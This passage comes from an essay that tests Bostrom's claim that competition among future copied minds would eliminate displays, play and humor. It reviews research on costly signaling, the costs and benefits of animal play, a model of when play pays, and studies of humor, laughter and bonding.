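Auditors might therefore need costly signals of their own. *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (2026) describes experiments by Jordan and colleagues in which people showed they were trustworthy by paying to punish someone who had broken a norm. But a few auditors with costly reputations could serve millions of clients, so their signals would preserve very little display.

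Observers could also do without both displays and audits if they believed what agents told them and punished the liars they caught. *How online misinformation works* (2025) notes that several species, including ground squirrels and vervet monkeys, ignore or shun individuals that often give unreliable signals. If observers detect half of all lies and impose a penalty of 12, an honest agent does better than with an audit:

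| Way of proving ability | Cost to a capable agent | Capable agent's gain | Incapable agent's gain from trying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Accurate audit | 1 | 9 | −1 |
| Plain statement, with penalties for lying | 0 | 10 | −1 on average |

The observers have to spend resources on investigating, however, and penalties deter only agents who still have something to lose. Számadó and colleagues cite evidence that some animals put more into sexual displays when they are close to death. A copy that was about to shut down might have just as little reason to be truthful.

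### Do honest signals have to be wasteful?

Audits cost honest agents little and are expensive to fake. Penn, Számadó and their co-authors argue that honest signals in general depend only on the high cost of faking. In the numerical example, incapable agents don't display because it would cost them 12 units. Observers could trust the display just as much if it cost capable agents nothing instead of 4.

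Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, prove this for a large class of models. A signaller of quality q asks for an amount z of some resource, as a chick asks its parents for food. The amount that it is best for the receiver to give is ẑ. Let B be the signaller's benefit from getting z, and T everything else that sending the signal does to its fitness. For honesty to be stable, T must have this form near ẑ:

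T = D(q) − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)²

where ε is greater than zero. When B and T are added together, the terms in B′ and B″ cancel, and the signaller's fitness is approximately

B(ẑ) + D(q) − ε(z − ẑ)²

The last term is the penalty for asking for more or less than the honest amount. D(q) is what an honest signaller gains or loses by signalling, apart from the receiver's response. Because D(q) stays the same whatever the signaller asks for, it doesn't affect whether cheating is worthwhile. It can be a cost, zero or a benefit. Számadó and colleagues find that honest signals can also be cost-free or beneficial when survival and reproduction are multiplied together, as in Grafen's model. Honest males bear a cost in that model because of Grafen's extra assumptions, such as that the worst males send no signal and bear no cost.

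Some of the evidence supports the critics. Peacocks with longer trains take off faster, and the train doesn't seem to hinder movement. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* reports an experiment with people that varied the cost of honest signals. People signalled honestly whenever the trade-off between the costs and benefits of signalling was suitably worse for low-quality senders, whether honest signals were costly, free or profitable.

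Other evidence is harder to interpret. *Maynard Smith revisited* cites an experiment in which blue jays stayed honest when signals were costly but not when the cost was low. That result fits both views if lowering the cost of the signal also lowered the cost of cheating. The cost of cheating is also hard to measure in the wild. *Escalated begging does not compromise nestling health* points out that it might show up only if researchers made chicks beg more than they needed to, and well-fed chicks don't beg voluntarily.

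The proof shows that low-cost honest signals are possible, not that they are common. Számadó and colleagues also accept that their model can't guarantee that honest communication will evolve. Part of the dispute is over the word "costly". In *Costly signalling theories*, Fraser (2011) counts signals as costly when punishment of liars keeps them honest, even if honest signallers lose nothing.

If the critics are right, a signal can be reliable without being wasteful, as long as cheating would leave the signaller worse off. Competition should then favor whichever reliable signal takes capable agents the fewest resources, which strengthens Bostrom's point about audits. The time and skill that art takes would not protect it. They might have done so if signals had to be wasteful to be believed, because competitors could never have economized on them.

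Under the same theory, some displays could survive even when an audit is available. If a display took only half a unit of a capable agent's resources, it would take less than the audit, and the agent would have no reason to switch. A joke, if it signals anything, may be a display of this kind, since a quick-witted person can make one in seconds. If a display had another benefit that outweighed the resources it took, agents would keep it even if audits took none, though the other benefit would then be protecting it.

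### Which displays would survive

Bostrom's example of a worthless display is the potlatch, a ceremony of the Kwakiutl people of the American Northwest. He quotes a paper by Kansa that describes rival chiefs competing by publicly destroying vast amounts of accumulated wealth. Bostrom also mentions fashion trends and the macho posturing that leads to gang violence. He accepts that humor, music and poetry improve life apart from any social benefits, but doubts that these displays do.

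A chief would lose as much wealth by giving it away as by destroying it, so cost alone can't explain why he would destroy it. *A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* argues more generally that costly signalling theory struggles to explain why a culture adopts one costly signal out of the many available. Penn and Számadó similarly object that Veblen never explained why the rich don't show off by buying useful things that the poor can't afford.

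Zahavi expected displays to test whatever quality mattered to the audience. An animal that needed to prove it used energy well, for example, would do so by wasting energy. By that reasoning, future workers would display speed or accuracy, perhaps by solving puzzles against the clock. Some people would enjoy that, but it would be a narrow substitute for music.

Competition between groups might at least discourage the potlatch. A group whose leaders competed by building roads would be richer than one whose leaders burned their stores, and Kansa counts modern states' huge road systems among flamboyant displays. But this selection favors useful displays, not beautiful ones, so it would not help the nightingale against the toad.

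The audience's tastes might help art survive. A display works only if others notice it, and as long as the observers have roughly human minds, a song will hold their attention better than a croak. But listening takes time, and an observer who checked certificates instead could spend that time working.

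## Animal play: field studies and experiments on its costs and benefits

Costly signaling can't fully explain play, because a signal needs an audience and many animals play alone. A sea lion, for example, may throw a piece of kelp into the air and try to catch it with no other sea lion taking part. Animal play also bears on Bostrom's argument, because wild animals have lived under competitive selection for millions of years, often with too little to eat, and their young still play.

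### What counts as play

Most researchers use five criteria that the biologist Gordon Burghardt published in 2005. Llamazares-Martín and Palagi, in *Playing on the edge of the sea*, apply them to sea lions, fur seals and walruses. Behavior counts as play if it:

1. is not fully functional in the form or setting in which it appears;
2. is spontaneous and rewarding in itself;
3. differs from the serious behavior it resembles, for example because it is exaggerated or appears earlier in life;
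4. recurs, but not in a rigid, stereotyped way;
5. occurs when the animal is free from serious stress, such as hunger or a nearby predator.

A sea lion pup that climbs over its mother and bites her face meets all five criteria for play. The biting brings no immediate benefit, but the pup starts it unprompted and does it repeatedly. Only young pups do this, at an age when their mother's milk covers their needs.

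Karl Groos, whose book on animal play appeared in English in 1898, thought play was practice for serious behavior such as hunting, fighting and escape. In 2001 Marek Špinka and colleagues proposed a broader version, in which play trains animals for the unexpected. An animal that somersaults or lets a weaker partner pin it down loses control for a moment and learns to recover while mistakes are still harmless. Burghardt gave more weight to spare resources. Young mammals have a steady supply of milk and few urgent tasks, so they have time and energy for behavior that has no immediate benefit.

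These theories are compatible, since surplus energy may explain when an animal plays and practice may explain how it benefits. But in a Malthusian future, play that only used up surplus energy would end when the surplus did, and competitors would lose nothing by giving it up. If play is practice, competitors who gave it up would have to learn the skills some other way.

### Inferring a benefit from persistence

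Weller, Turner and colleagues (2020), in *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests*, give the usual reason for thinking that play must be useful. Play is costly, yet it occurs in many species and has persisted for a very long time, so its benefits must outweigh its costs. Bostrom reasons similarly about dancing and joking.

This inference doesn't identify the benefit, and it has exceptions, since play could persist as a by-product of some other trait. *Selection for tameness alters play-like behaviour in red junglefowl* (2025) shows that selection for another trait can change play. It compared lines of the chicken's wild ancestor that researchers had bred for high or low fear of humans. The researchers hadn't selected the birds for play, but the tamer line came to do more locomotor play and the more fearful line more social play.

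Useless play can even spread because it harms competitors. *The practicality of practice* (Mallpress and Špinka, 2023) describes a simulation by Auerbach and colleagues in which some individuals sometimes played when they could have rested. Play had no benefit, yet a small part of the population ended up playing. The players used up the shared food faster, which harmed the others.

The inference is therefore only as good as the evidence that play places a substantial burden on animals. If the burden is negligible, natural selection might not have removed play even if it were useless.

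### What play costs

Some young animals spend a lot of time playing. *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context* (Kunz, Falkner and colleagues, 2024) cites field data in which unweaned orangutans spent 15 to 45 percent of their time in solitary play. But time is a poor measure of what an animal gives up by playing if it would otherwise have rested, so most research has looked at energy, growth and danger.

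Miller and Byers (1991), in *Energetic Cost of Locomotor Play in Pronghorn Fawns*, calculated that a young pronghorn, a North American relative of the antelopes, could expect to weigh 7 percent more by its twelfth week if it never played and put the energy into growth. They did not compare playful fawns with idle ones. Lee (2015), in *Play linked to sluggish growth in infant monkeys*, reports that play takes at most 9 percent of a kitten's daily energy and that many researchers had come to regard such costs as minor.

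Berghänel, Schülke and Ostner (2015), in *Locomotor play drives motor skill acquisition at the expense of growth*, found a much larger cost in wild Assamese macaques in Thailand. They measured the monkeys' growth from photographs and recorded their play and the food available in the forest. Even when food was only moderately scarce, differences in play accounted for up to half of the variation in growth. Lee puts the reduction in growth at 30 percent. Males played more than females and grew less.

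This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that play uses only the energy left over from growth. A hidden advantage is also unlikely to explain it. A monkey with better food or fewer parasites should both play more and grow faster, which would make play seem to slow growth less than it does. According to Innovations Report's *A childhood dilemma*, the more playful monkeys also risk maturing later and having fewer offspring.

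Play can also be fatal. In 1991, Robert Harcourt reported on South American sea lions he had watched hunting young fur seals. According to Llamazares-Martín and Palagi, he recorded 102 attacks and 26 kills, and 85 percent of the victims were playing in tidal pools when they died. The pups spent only about 6 percent of their time playing. Taken at face value, these percentages imply that an hour of play was roughly 90 times as dangerous as an hour of anything else. Some of that danger must come from the place, since sea lions could also have reached a pup resting in the same pool. But if pups go to the pools to play, that danger is still a risk of playing.

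### Do playful animals do better?

Vigorous play was linked to slower growth in the macaques, but also to earlier development of motor skills, which help a monkey flee or fight. The more time an infant had spent in vigorous play before it acquired a new skill, the earlier in life it mastered that skill. Because the play came first, it is less likely that skill simply led to play, but a third factor, such as food, could still have caused both. In research on the same monkeys, *Prenatal stress effects in a wild, long-lived primate* reports that when less food was available after birth, the young grew less, played less and learned motor skills more slowly. Berghänel and colleagues measured the food supply and could partly account for its effects, but they could not control which monkeys played.

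The best evidence on survival comes from bears. Robert Fagen's ten-year field study on Admiralty Island in Alaska linked play in brown bears to long-term survival, according to the National Institute for Play. Webber and Lee (2020), in *Play in Elephants*, note that the more playful cubs survived better even after the researchers controlled for the mothers' condition. But some cubs could have both played more and survived better because they were healthier for reasons unrelated to their mothers. Research on horses has also connected play with better condition in foals, but the mother's investment in the foal preceded both.

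Webber and Lee report that elephant calves that played little also grew more slowly and were more likely to die. Among the macaques, by contrast, it was the playful infants that grew more slowly. This difference is more likely to arise because sickly elephant calves have little energy for either play or growth than because play has opposite effects on growth in the two species. If so, elephant calves that play more could survive more often even if play itself has no effect.

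Among wild chimpanzees, social play is correlated with reaching several milestones, including first traveling alone and first grooming animals outside the family. *A systematic review of play invitation signals in great apes* (2026) cites this as evidence that early play helps young apes acquire further skills. But play may not be the cause, because a fast-developing chimpanzee might start both playing and traveling early.

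Studies that looked for specific benefits of play have often failed to find them. Lynda Sharpe followed wild meerkats, small mongooses that live in groups and play-fight often. Weller and colleagues cite her finding that young meerkats that play-fought more were no more successful in later contests. In her other studies, play predicted neither less aggression nor stronger social bonds. Researchers had proposed these benefits most often for social play, and meerkats seemed well suited to show them.

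Otters provide another negative result. Many captive otters lie on their backs and pass a stone rapidly between their paws. In *The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters*, Allison, Reed and colleagues (2020) suspected that this juggling maintains the dexterity Asian small-clawed otters need to get crabs and shellfish out of their shells. They watched about 50 otters of two species, then gave them medicine bottles, slit tennis balls and toy bricks with minced meat inside. Frequent jugglers extracted the meat no faster than the others.

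The otters also juggled more when they were hungry, which fits poorly with the surplus energy theory. Juggling may be a misdirected attempt to feed. If so, it barely meets Burghardt's fifth criterion, and the result is weaker evidence about play than it seems.

Pigs should be good subjects for testing whether play fighting prepares animals for real fights, because they use similar moves in both. Turner, Weller and colleagues (2020), in *Play fighting social networks do not predict injuries from later aggression*, filmed 263 piglets over six days before weaning. At eight weeks each pig met a stranger in an arena, and the researchers later mixed the pigs into new groups. Piglets that many partners had invited to play had fewer bite marks after the one-on-one contest. No other measure of play clearly predicted injuries, then or after the mixing. With so many measures and three occasions, a single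 positive result could easily be due to chance.

Weller and colleagues studied how pigs from the same research program decided when to give up a fight. In 19 pairs of playful pigs, the cost of a contest followed the pattern expected if each animal fought according to its own strength, while 19 pairs that had played little showed no clear pattern. The researchers had expected playful pigs to judge their opponents too, but apparently they did not. Play may therefore teach a pig how strong it is without making it better at fighting. An earlier study found that play fighting made females more likely to win later contests and males less likely.

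These null results and the bear study do not refute each other. Mallpress and Špinka point out that the benefits of play are probably delayed, fairly weak and complicated, so a field study can easily miss them. Different kinds of play may also have different effects. But the null results count against the assumption that play fighting must be good practice because it looks like practice.

### Experiments that change how much animals play

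Experiments can rule out hidden causes, and the easiest way to change how much animals play is to change how much they eat. Sharpe, Clutton-Brock and colleagues (2002) found in *Experimental provisioning increases play in free-ranging meerkats* that wild meerkats given extra food for 48 weeks played more than twice as much as controls. Well-fed meerkats also have more free time because they need to forage less, but a shorter feeding experiment showed that the extra energy itself contributed to the increase.

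Animals given less food play less, though they do not stop altogether. *Play Behavior* (1982) reports that white-tailed deer fawns whose milk was cut by a third played 35 percent less and grazed 62 percent more, which made up for nearly all the missing energy. *Calves fed more milk prioritise play over feeding in a hole-board test* (2026) similarly reports that, in an arena with buckets of food, calves on a small milk allowance ran about less than calves on a larger one.

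These experiments show that energy limits play, as the surplus theory predicts, but not that play is beneficial. Sharpe and colleagues concluded that play must be adaptive because it takes energy that young meerkats could have used to improve their chances of breeding later. This is the argument from persistence again, and Sharpe looked for the benefit in meerkats without finding one.

The fawns are the more informative case for what happens near subsistence. They cut play by about the same proportion as their milk had fallen, rather than giving it up first. But Lee notes that monkeys stop playing when food is very scarce, and that dairy calves stop during weaning.

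To find out what play does, researchers have to prevent it without changing anything else. In *Disruption of social play influences development of caution in juvenile ground squirrels*, Ryan, Kuan and Nunes (2024) came close to this with wild Belding's ground squirrels in California. They randomly assigned 21 litters to three groups. In one group, whenever the young squirrels played, an observer walked toward them until they stopped. In another, the observer walked through the area every five minutes but waited for any play to finish. Nobody disturbed the third group.

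A person walked toward each squirrel at the start and end of the roughly two weeks in which these squirrels do most of their playing, and measured the distances at which it noticed and fled. The distances were similar across groups at the start, but they increased less among squirrels whose play the observer had interrupted than in either of the other groups. Ryan and colleagues take this as evidence that play helps young squirrels become cautious, which matters because they have many predators.

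Another possible explanation is that the interrupted squirrels had become used to being approached. A person had walked straight at them many times without harming them, and the test repeated this at the same pace. The walks through the control group's area make this explanation less likely, but those walks were not aimed at particular squirrels. A test with a model hawk or a recorded alarm call would help settle the matter.

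Laboratory work on rats allows much tighter control. Researchers have raised young rats alone, or with adult companions that seldom play, and compared them with rats raised among playful peers. Ryan and colleagues count rats among the species in which play is critical for competent social behavior in adulthood, and Lee reports that the brain cells of play-deprived animals are less well connected. But a rat raised alone lacks touch, warmth and company as well as play. An adult companion supplies the first three but still differs from a litter of young rats in ways other than play. Even so, this is the strongest experimental evidence that play contributes to development. It does not show how much that contribution would benefit a wild rat, which also has to find food and avoid predators.

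### A model of when play pays

A model can show what would have to be true for play to be worthwhile, though not that play is useful in any real species. Mallpress and Špinka deliberately made it hard for play to be worthwhile in their model. In most versions, play uses more energy than foraging, brings in no food, and is a worse way to learn than the real activity.

The model follows a young mammal for 200 steps, from the time it can move about freely until sexual maturity. Its mother provides food for the first 50. At each step the animal decides how to use its spare time, after the feeding, sleep and grooming it needs to stay alive. These are the standard values in the version where play teaches the animal to avoid predators:

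| Activity | Energy used | Energy gained | Risk of death | Chance of improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest | 1 | 0 | 0.01% | 0 |
| Play | 3 | 0 | 0.02% | 50% |
| Foraging | 2 | 5, with a 70% chance | 0.5% for a beginner, 0.02% for an expert | 80% |

The animal succeeds if it reaches maturity with at least 150 units of energy. To find the best choice, Mallpress and Špinka start at the last step, where the outcome is known, and work backward. The value of any situation is the chance of eventual success if the animal chooses well from then on. After weaning, the value of playing is

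U_play = (1 − m) × [s × U*(x − c, a + 1) + (1 − s) × U*(x − c, a)]

where m is the risk of death during play, s is the chance of improving, c is the energy that play uses, x is the animal's energy and a is its ability. U* is the value of the situation it will be in at the next step. Foraging and rest have similar formulas, and the animal picks whichever activity has the highest value.

Play can be the better strategy even when it is an inferior form of practice, because it is safer. An animal that foraged throughout the first 50 steps would have about an 18 percent chance of dying in that time, despite learning all the while, compared with 1 percent for an animal that played. The animal that played would learn less, but it would be about a quarter of the way to full ability when it began to forage, so its risk of dying at each step would be 0.38 percent instead of 0.5 percent. It would have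 lost some energy, but it would have 150 steps left to make up the loss.

In this version of the model, animals that start with 100 units of energy spend all their spare time playing until weaning, and much less afterward. The best choice also depends on energy reserves. A hungry animal should forage despite the danger, and a very well-fed one should rest.

Play depends especially on two conditions. Foraging has to be at least six times as dangerous for a beginner as play, or play takes up less than 5 percent of the animal's spare time. Play also falls below 5 percent if the animal matures before about step 175, because it then has too little time to put off foraging.

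Fur seals don't seem to meet the first condition, at least when they play in tidal pools. Mallpress and Špinka accept that play may not be safer than foraging in every species.

The other versions change what play teaches. If play improves hunting, as it might in cats, about 40 percent of the young play at any time during the first 30 steps, but almost none do after weaning. This result requires the animal to begin as a very poor hunter, with at most a 10 percent chance of success, and play disappears if it uses any more energy or teaches any less than in the standard case.

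If play improves the animal's chances of mating and foraging does not, play persists even when it improves ability only once in 100 attempts, or when it uses 14 units of energy instead of 3. That is not surprising, since the animal has no other way to learn mating skills. In the last version of the model, foraging teaches these skills better than play does, as it might in wolves that hunt together. Animals still play once they have built up their reserves, because play is safer.

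In the last version, energy beyond the 150 units is normally worth nothing to the animals, so they have little reason to keep foraging. When Mallpress and Špinka gave the extra energy even a little value, play in this version became very rare. This matters for Bostrom's argument because extra energy would also have value to a fitness-maximizer that could turn every spare unit into more copies of itself. In the other three versions, though, the amount of play hardly changed. An agent that cares only about reproduction should still play if that is the safest or only way to acquire an ability it needs.

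### Why not just practice?

Nothing in the model is specific to play. Mallpress and Špinka say that the activity they call play could equally be training or deliberate practice, and they quote the zoologist Caroline Loizos's objection that "there is no reason why the animal should not just practise". Athletes who want to improve a particular movement, for example, repeat it under a coach's eye rather than playing around and hoping to come across it.

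Mallpress and Špinka can only speculate about what play offers that perfect repetition doesn't. Real prey dodges and real ground is uneven, so the varied and exaggerated movements of play may be closer to what an animal will need. Play may also train several abilities at once, such as balance, reaction time and composure. And it may lead an animal to discover actions it would never have thought to practice.

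Some recent work fits these suggestions. *Patterns of object play behaviour and its functional implications*, a 2025 field study of free-flying ravens, found that the birds played longer with unfamiliar objects and that object play declined with age, as one would expect if play helped them explore. Ravens are scavengers that eat almost anything, so knowing about many objects could be useful to them. But the researchers observed the ravens without changing how much they played, so they could not show that the more playful birds found more food. *From welfare indicator to welfare contributor* (2025) argues that play builds flexibility and resilience in captive animals, which would support the idea that play is training for the unexpected.

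Real challenges may take the place of play for young elephants. Webber and Lee found that captive Asian calves played most and wild African calves played least, although they had expected wild calves to play more because wild calves have more partners and a greater variety of them. They think that wild calves have enough to do in keeping up with their mothers, finding food and avoiding predators, while captive calves may use play to create challenges that their surroundings lack.

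### Would copied minds need to play?

The most likely function of animal play is to prepare young animals by letting them acquire skills, find out what they can do and learn to recover from surprises. The evidence is reasonably good for motor skills in macaques and social competence in rats, but weak for fighting ability.

Future competitors would still need skills, and they would need to explore whenever their work or surroundings changed. Designers already reward some learning programs for reaching unfamiliar situations. But an emulation of an adult would start with everything that adult had learned, so it would not need a childhood, which is when animals do most of their playing.

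Someone would still have to grow up before being copied. If one person had a 20-year childhood and emulators later made a million copies, that would be about ten and a half minutes of childhood per copy. A playful childhood would then hardly be a competitive disadvantage. It might even be an advantage, since any small improvement in the original would benefit every copy. Play could then survive in the development of new minds while taking up almost none of the population's time. Later exploration could also take up very little, because when a job changed, one copy could experiment with it and the employer could replace the others with copies of that one.

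The amount of exploration that remained would depend on the work, because agents that faced a different problem every day would have more use for it than agents that did the same thing a trillion times. The endless drudgery Bostrom imagines is close to the worst case for play, because deliberate practice works best on tasks that don't vary.

Emulations would also have more efficient ways to learn than play. In the model, animals play because a beginner's mistakes in the real world can be fatal. An emulation with a recent backup would lose only the time since that backup, so it could often learn on the job, which is faster in most versions of the model. Where mistakes would damage something else, it could practice in a simulation. A pilot in a flight simulator can rehearse an engine failure twenty times in an afternoon, whereas play produces rare problems only by luck. Play's advantage is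 that nobody has to think of the problem beforehand. A simulation with enough random variation might share that advantage, although its designers would still decide what could vary.

People might not recognize the result as play. A copy that ran through random emergencies because its employer had calculated the return would be practicing and exploring, but it would not meet Burghardt's second criterion unless it also enjoyed them. Enjoyment might survive if it made minds explore more readily or for longer. Animals apparently play because they find it rewarding, without knowing its benefits. But an employer who could adjust a worker's motives directly might make the worker explore just as persistently without enjoying it.

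Adult play is the most vulnerable to competition. Ravens and elephants continue to play as adults, and otters juggle stones into old age, but almost all the benefits researchers have found come from play in the young. Allison and colleagues say the reasons for object play in adults are poorly understood. In an economy of emulations, most of them would be copies of adults, so adult play would have to be useful to survive competition there.

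## Humor: studies of attraction, bonding and reasoning

Human laughter probably developed from the panting of apes at play. Adult humans laugh mostly in conversation, and theories of why they do so have to distinguish humor, mirth and laughter. Humor is making and understanding jokes, mirth is the pleasure of finding something funny, and laughter is the sound. People can feel mirth in silence or laugh out of politeness without feeling any. Researchers have proposed a different hidden function for each. Humor might attract mates, laughter might hold groups together, and mirth might reward people for noticing their mistakes.

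### Jokes as a display of intelligence

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller has argued that joking evolved at least partly because it attracted mates. On his view, a good joke is hard to produce without intelligence and creativity, so it is a reliable sign of both. If he is right, intelligent people should be funnier, and funnier people should have more success with mates.

In *Humor ability reveals intelligence, predicts mating success, and is higher in males* (2011), Greengross and Miller tested these predictions on 200 male and 200 female students at the University of New Mexico. The students took a vocabulary test and a short abstract reasoning test, and had ten minutes to write captions for three *New Yorker* cartoons. Six student judges who knew nothing about the writers rated every caption from 1 to 7. The judges found most captions not funny at all, so Greengross and Miller scored each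 student on their best caption for each cartoon.

Funniness had a correlation of 0.38 with vocabulary and 0.25 with abstract reasoning, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Earlier studies had found correlations between 0.12 and 0.52. If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.38 means that a student who is funnier than average has about a 62 percent chance of having an above-average vocabulary, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated.

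The link to mating was much weaker. The students answered questions about their sexual history, such as how many partners and one-night stands they had ever had. The correlation with funniness was 0.13 for men and 0.14 for women, so differences in funniness accounted for about 2 percent of the differences in sexual history. Some of that may be due to age, because older students wrote funnier captions and had also had more time to find partners. Greengross and Miller left age out of their main regression, but their published correlations imply that holding it constant would lower these figures to about 0.08 for men and 0.12 for women.

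They also concluded that intelligence attracts mates mainly when people show it through humor. Among the men, however, there was hardly any sign that intelligence attracted mates, since mating success had a correlation of 0.05 with vocabulary and −0.14 with abstract reasoning.

Other research gives the theory mixed support. Greengross (2009) found that funniness was related to intelligence among students but not among comedians, perhaps because practice matters more for people who joke for a living. *Broadening Humor* compared intelligence with eight comic styles, such as wit, satire and sarcasm. Only wit correlated with measured verbal intelligence (0.19). Wit correlated more strongly with people's ratings of their own verbal intelligence (0.48), so part of the link may be that witty people think of themselves as clever.

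Greengross and Miller also cite behavioral-genetic studies of relatives such as twins, which found that humor is partly heritable, as it would have to be if it displayed good genes. But most psychological traits are partly heritable, including many that nobody regards as courtship displays.

Studies of what people want in a partner are hard to interpret because "a good sense of humor" can mean being funny or laughing at a partner's jokes. A meta-analysis of 34 studies found that men and women wanted a good sense of humor equally. But *Neural Correlates of Sex/Gender Differences in Humor Processing for Different Joke Types* cites an experiment in which women tended to choose a man who made them laugh, while men tended to choose a woman who laughed at their jokes. In *Do women seek humorousness in men because it signals intelligence?*, Weisfeld, Nowak and colleagues found that husbands made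 their wives laugh more than the reverse in the United States, Britain, China and Turkey, but wives were the funnier partners in Russia.

Even if humor attracts mates, it may not do so by revealing intelligence. *Strategically Funny* lists several rival explanations: a joke might test whether romantic interest is mutual, reveal shared knowledge, or make time together pleasant. Some humor may not be aimed at mates. In *The motive of competition but not courtship positively correlates with self-reported use*, people who reported using more aggressive humor tended to have stronger motives to compete, but not stronger motives to court.

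If humor mainly displays intelligence to mates, it is unlikely to last among agents that copy themselves and so don't need mates. They might still want to impress employers or allies, but an employer could learn more about their intelligence from the vocabulary test than from the captions.

### Most laughter does not follow a joke

The neuroscientist Robert Provine first studied laughter by showing people television comedy in his laboratory, but they hardly laughed. Edge's *SCIENCE TIMES FINDINGS* describes how he then observed thousands of laughs on sidewalks and in shopping malls. Between 80 and 90 percent of them followed ordinary remarks such as "I know" or "I'll see you guys later."

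*Robert Provine* (Scott, Cai and Billing, 2022) reviews later findings by Provine and others. People are about 30 times as likely to laugh in company as alone, and the speaker usually laughs most in a conversation. Three- and four-year-olds were eight times as likely to laugh at something funny when other children were present. Laughter is also contagious, especially between people who know each other.

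Scott and colleagues illustrate this with a 1991 BBC radio broadcast in which Jonathan Agnew and Brian Johnston were summarizing a day of cricket. A batsman had tried to step over his wicket and knocked part of it off. Agnew said the batsman "just didn't quite get his leg over", which is also British slang for having sex. Johnston kept reading out scores while Agnew laughed in the background, but about 30 seconds later Johnston was laughing too hard to speak. Scott and colleagues don't think the joke was very funny. They suspect that each man was soon laughing mainly because the other was, and that two strangers might not have reacted this way.

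A theory of jokes can therefore explain only a small part of laughter. The rest looks more like something people do to get along.

### Shared laughter, pain and closeness

The psychologist Robin Dunbar thinks laughter replaced some of the grooming that other primates use to form bonds. Monkeys and apes pick through each other's fur, which releases endorphins, the brain's own opiates. But grooming is slow and usually involves only two animals, and no primate species spends more than about 18.5 percent of the day on it.

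In *Laughter and its role in the evolution of human social bonding*, Dunbar (2022) estimates the percentage of the day that a group needs for grooming as

−0.223 + 0.269 × group size

For human groups of about 154 people, Dunbar's formula predicts that grooming would take 41 percent of the day. People in seven societies spent about 20 percent of the day socializing. Laughter would save time because several people can laugh together, with an average of 2.7 people doing so in everyday conversation. Dunbar calculates that about 21 minutes of laughter a day would have let early humans add some 30 members to their groups. The calculation is speculative because he fitted the formula to primate groups with fewer than 45 members and estimated the size of early human groups from fossil skulls.

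The claim that laughter releases endorphins is easier to test, though endorphins are hard to measure directly. Researchers usually measure pain tolerance instead, since endorphins dull pain. *Social laughter is correlated with an elevated pain threshold* (2011) reports six experiments by Dunbar and colleagues. People watched comedy or something more serious, and the researchers timed how long they could bear a freezing sleeve, a tight blood-pressure cuff or sitting against a wall without a chair. According to the Royal Society's *Laughter is the best medicine* (2011), 15 minutes of comedy with others raised the pain threshold by about 10 percent on average. Scientific American's *Laugh so you don't cry* notes that pain tolerance is only an indirect measure of endorphins, and that nobody counted laughs at the live shows in one experiment.

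Brain scans of 12 men gave more direct evidence. Their brains released more opioids after they had watched comedy with two friends than after half an hour alone. But being with friends may have caused some of the difference. Medical Xpress (2017) also quoted an outside expert who thought the researchers were assuming a lot from 12 people.

In *Laughter influences social bonding but not prosocial generosity to friends and strangers*, Dunbar, Frangou and colleagues (2021) tested whether laughter brings people closer. In their first experiment, 62 people watched comedy alone, comedy in a group of four, or a golf lesson alone. Among men, but not women, those who laughed more had a larger increase in pain tolerance. In the second, 52 students watched nine minutes of comedy or a wildlife documentary in groups of strangers. This time pain tolerance rose more after comedy. The students also rated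 how close they felt to their group by choosing among pairs of circles that overlapped more or less. Women felt closer to their group after comedy, while men's ratings changed much less.

In the second experiment, the correlation between laughter and the change in pain tolerance was 0.30 for both sexes, but the correlation between laughter and closeness was 0.62 for women and about zero for men. This is a problem for the endorphin theory, because if endorphins created the closeness, men who laughed more should have felt closer too. Dunbar and colleagues suggest that men's friendships may be more casual.

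Laughter did not reliably make people more generous. When students could make hypothetical offers of part of their £5 fee to someone else, comedy made no difference in the first experiment and a barely significant difference in the second. Dunbar and colleagues conclude that bonding and generosity may work through different mechanisms, and that people may need to meet many times before a bond makes them generous.

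Other findings count against a simple link between laughter and bonding. *Tendency to laugh is a stable trait* reports an experiment in which 66 people each talked with ten strangers. More than half of the variation in laughter came from differences between individuals, and a stronger tendency to laugh was associated with less enjoyable conversations. Perhaps some people laugh most when they are uncomfortable. *Only empathy-related traits, not being mimicked or endorphin release, influence social closeness*, a study of mimicry, found no effect of endorphins on closeness.

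*Relaxed vigilance* argues that people would have stopped laughing long ago if laughter brought no benefit. This argument from persistence is weaker for laughter than for play, because a few laughs in a conversation take very little time or energy.

If laughter does bond people, its future depends on whether competitors will still need informal bonds. Dunbar and colleagues distinguish personal networks, which rely on obligation and trust, from trade between strangers, which relies on rules. Emulations that cooperated only through enforceable contracts could do without personal networks. Teammates who had to help each other in ways their contracts didn't cover would still need them, unless they were copies with the same goals.

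For a team that needed bonds, laughter would take fairly little time. Dunbar's 21 minutes are about 3 percent of a 12-hour day. In the two-type calculation, agents who spent that much time laughing would complete 97 doublings while their rivals completed 100, so their numbers relative to those rivals would halve about every 33 periods. A 3 percent gain in productivity from better teamwork would make up for this. They would lose even less time if they laughed while discussing work.

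Emulations might have a more efficient substitute, however. If laughter works by releasing endorphins, software could produce the same effect directly and aim it at particular colleagues. The team would then feel close without humor. Real laughter also shows how someone feels, because listeners can tell spontaneous laughs from deliberate ones. It would lose that advantage if emulations could produce spontaneous-sounding laughter at will.

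Under this theory, competition could eliminate jokes more easily than laughter. Most laughter already happens without jokes, so a group could give up comedy and still keep its bonds.

### Mirth as a reward for finding mistakes

Matthew Hurley, Daniel Dennett and Reginald Adams proposed a third function in their book *Inside Jokes* (2011). To think quickly, people constantly fill gaps with assumptions they don't notice making. Some of these are false and would cause trouble if uncorrected. Checking them takes effort and seldom brings an immediate benefit, so Hurley, Dennett and Adams think evolution made checking pleasant, much as it made sugar taste sweet. In their theory, mirth is the pleasure of discovering that an assumption one had accepted without noticing was false, as long as the discovery isn't too upsetting.

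In an old joke, two fish are in a tank, and one asks the other, "Do you know how to drive this thing?" Listeners hear "fish" and picture an aquarium, although the joke never mentions one. The word "drive" makes no sense in an aquarium, so they go back, find their mistaken assumption and picture an armored vehicle instead. If the joke had begun with two fish in an armored vehicle, the question would be odd but not very funny, because listeners would have no mistake to discover.

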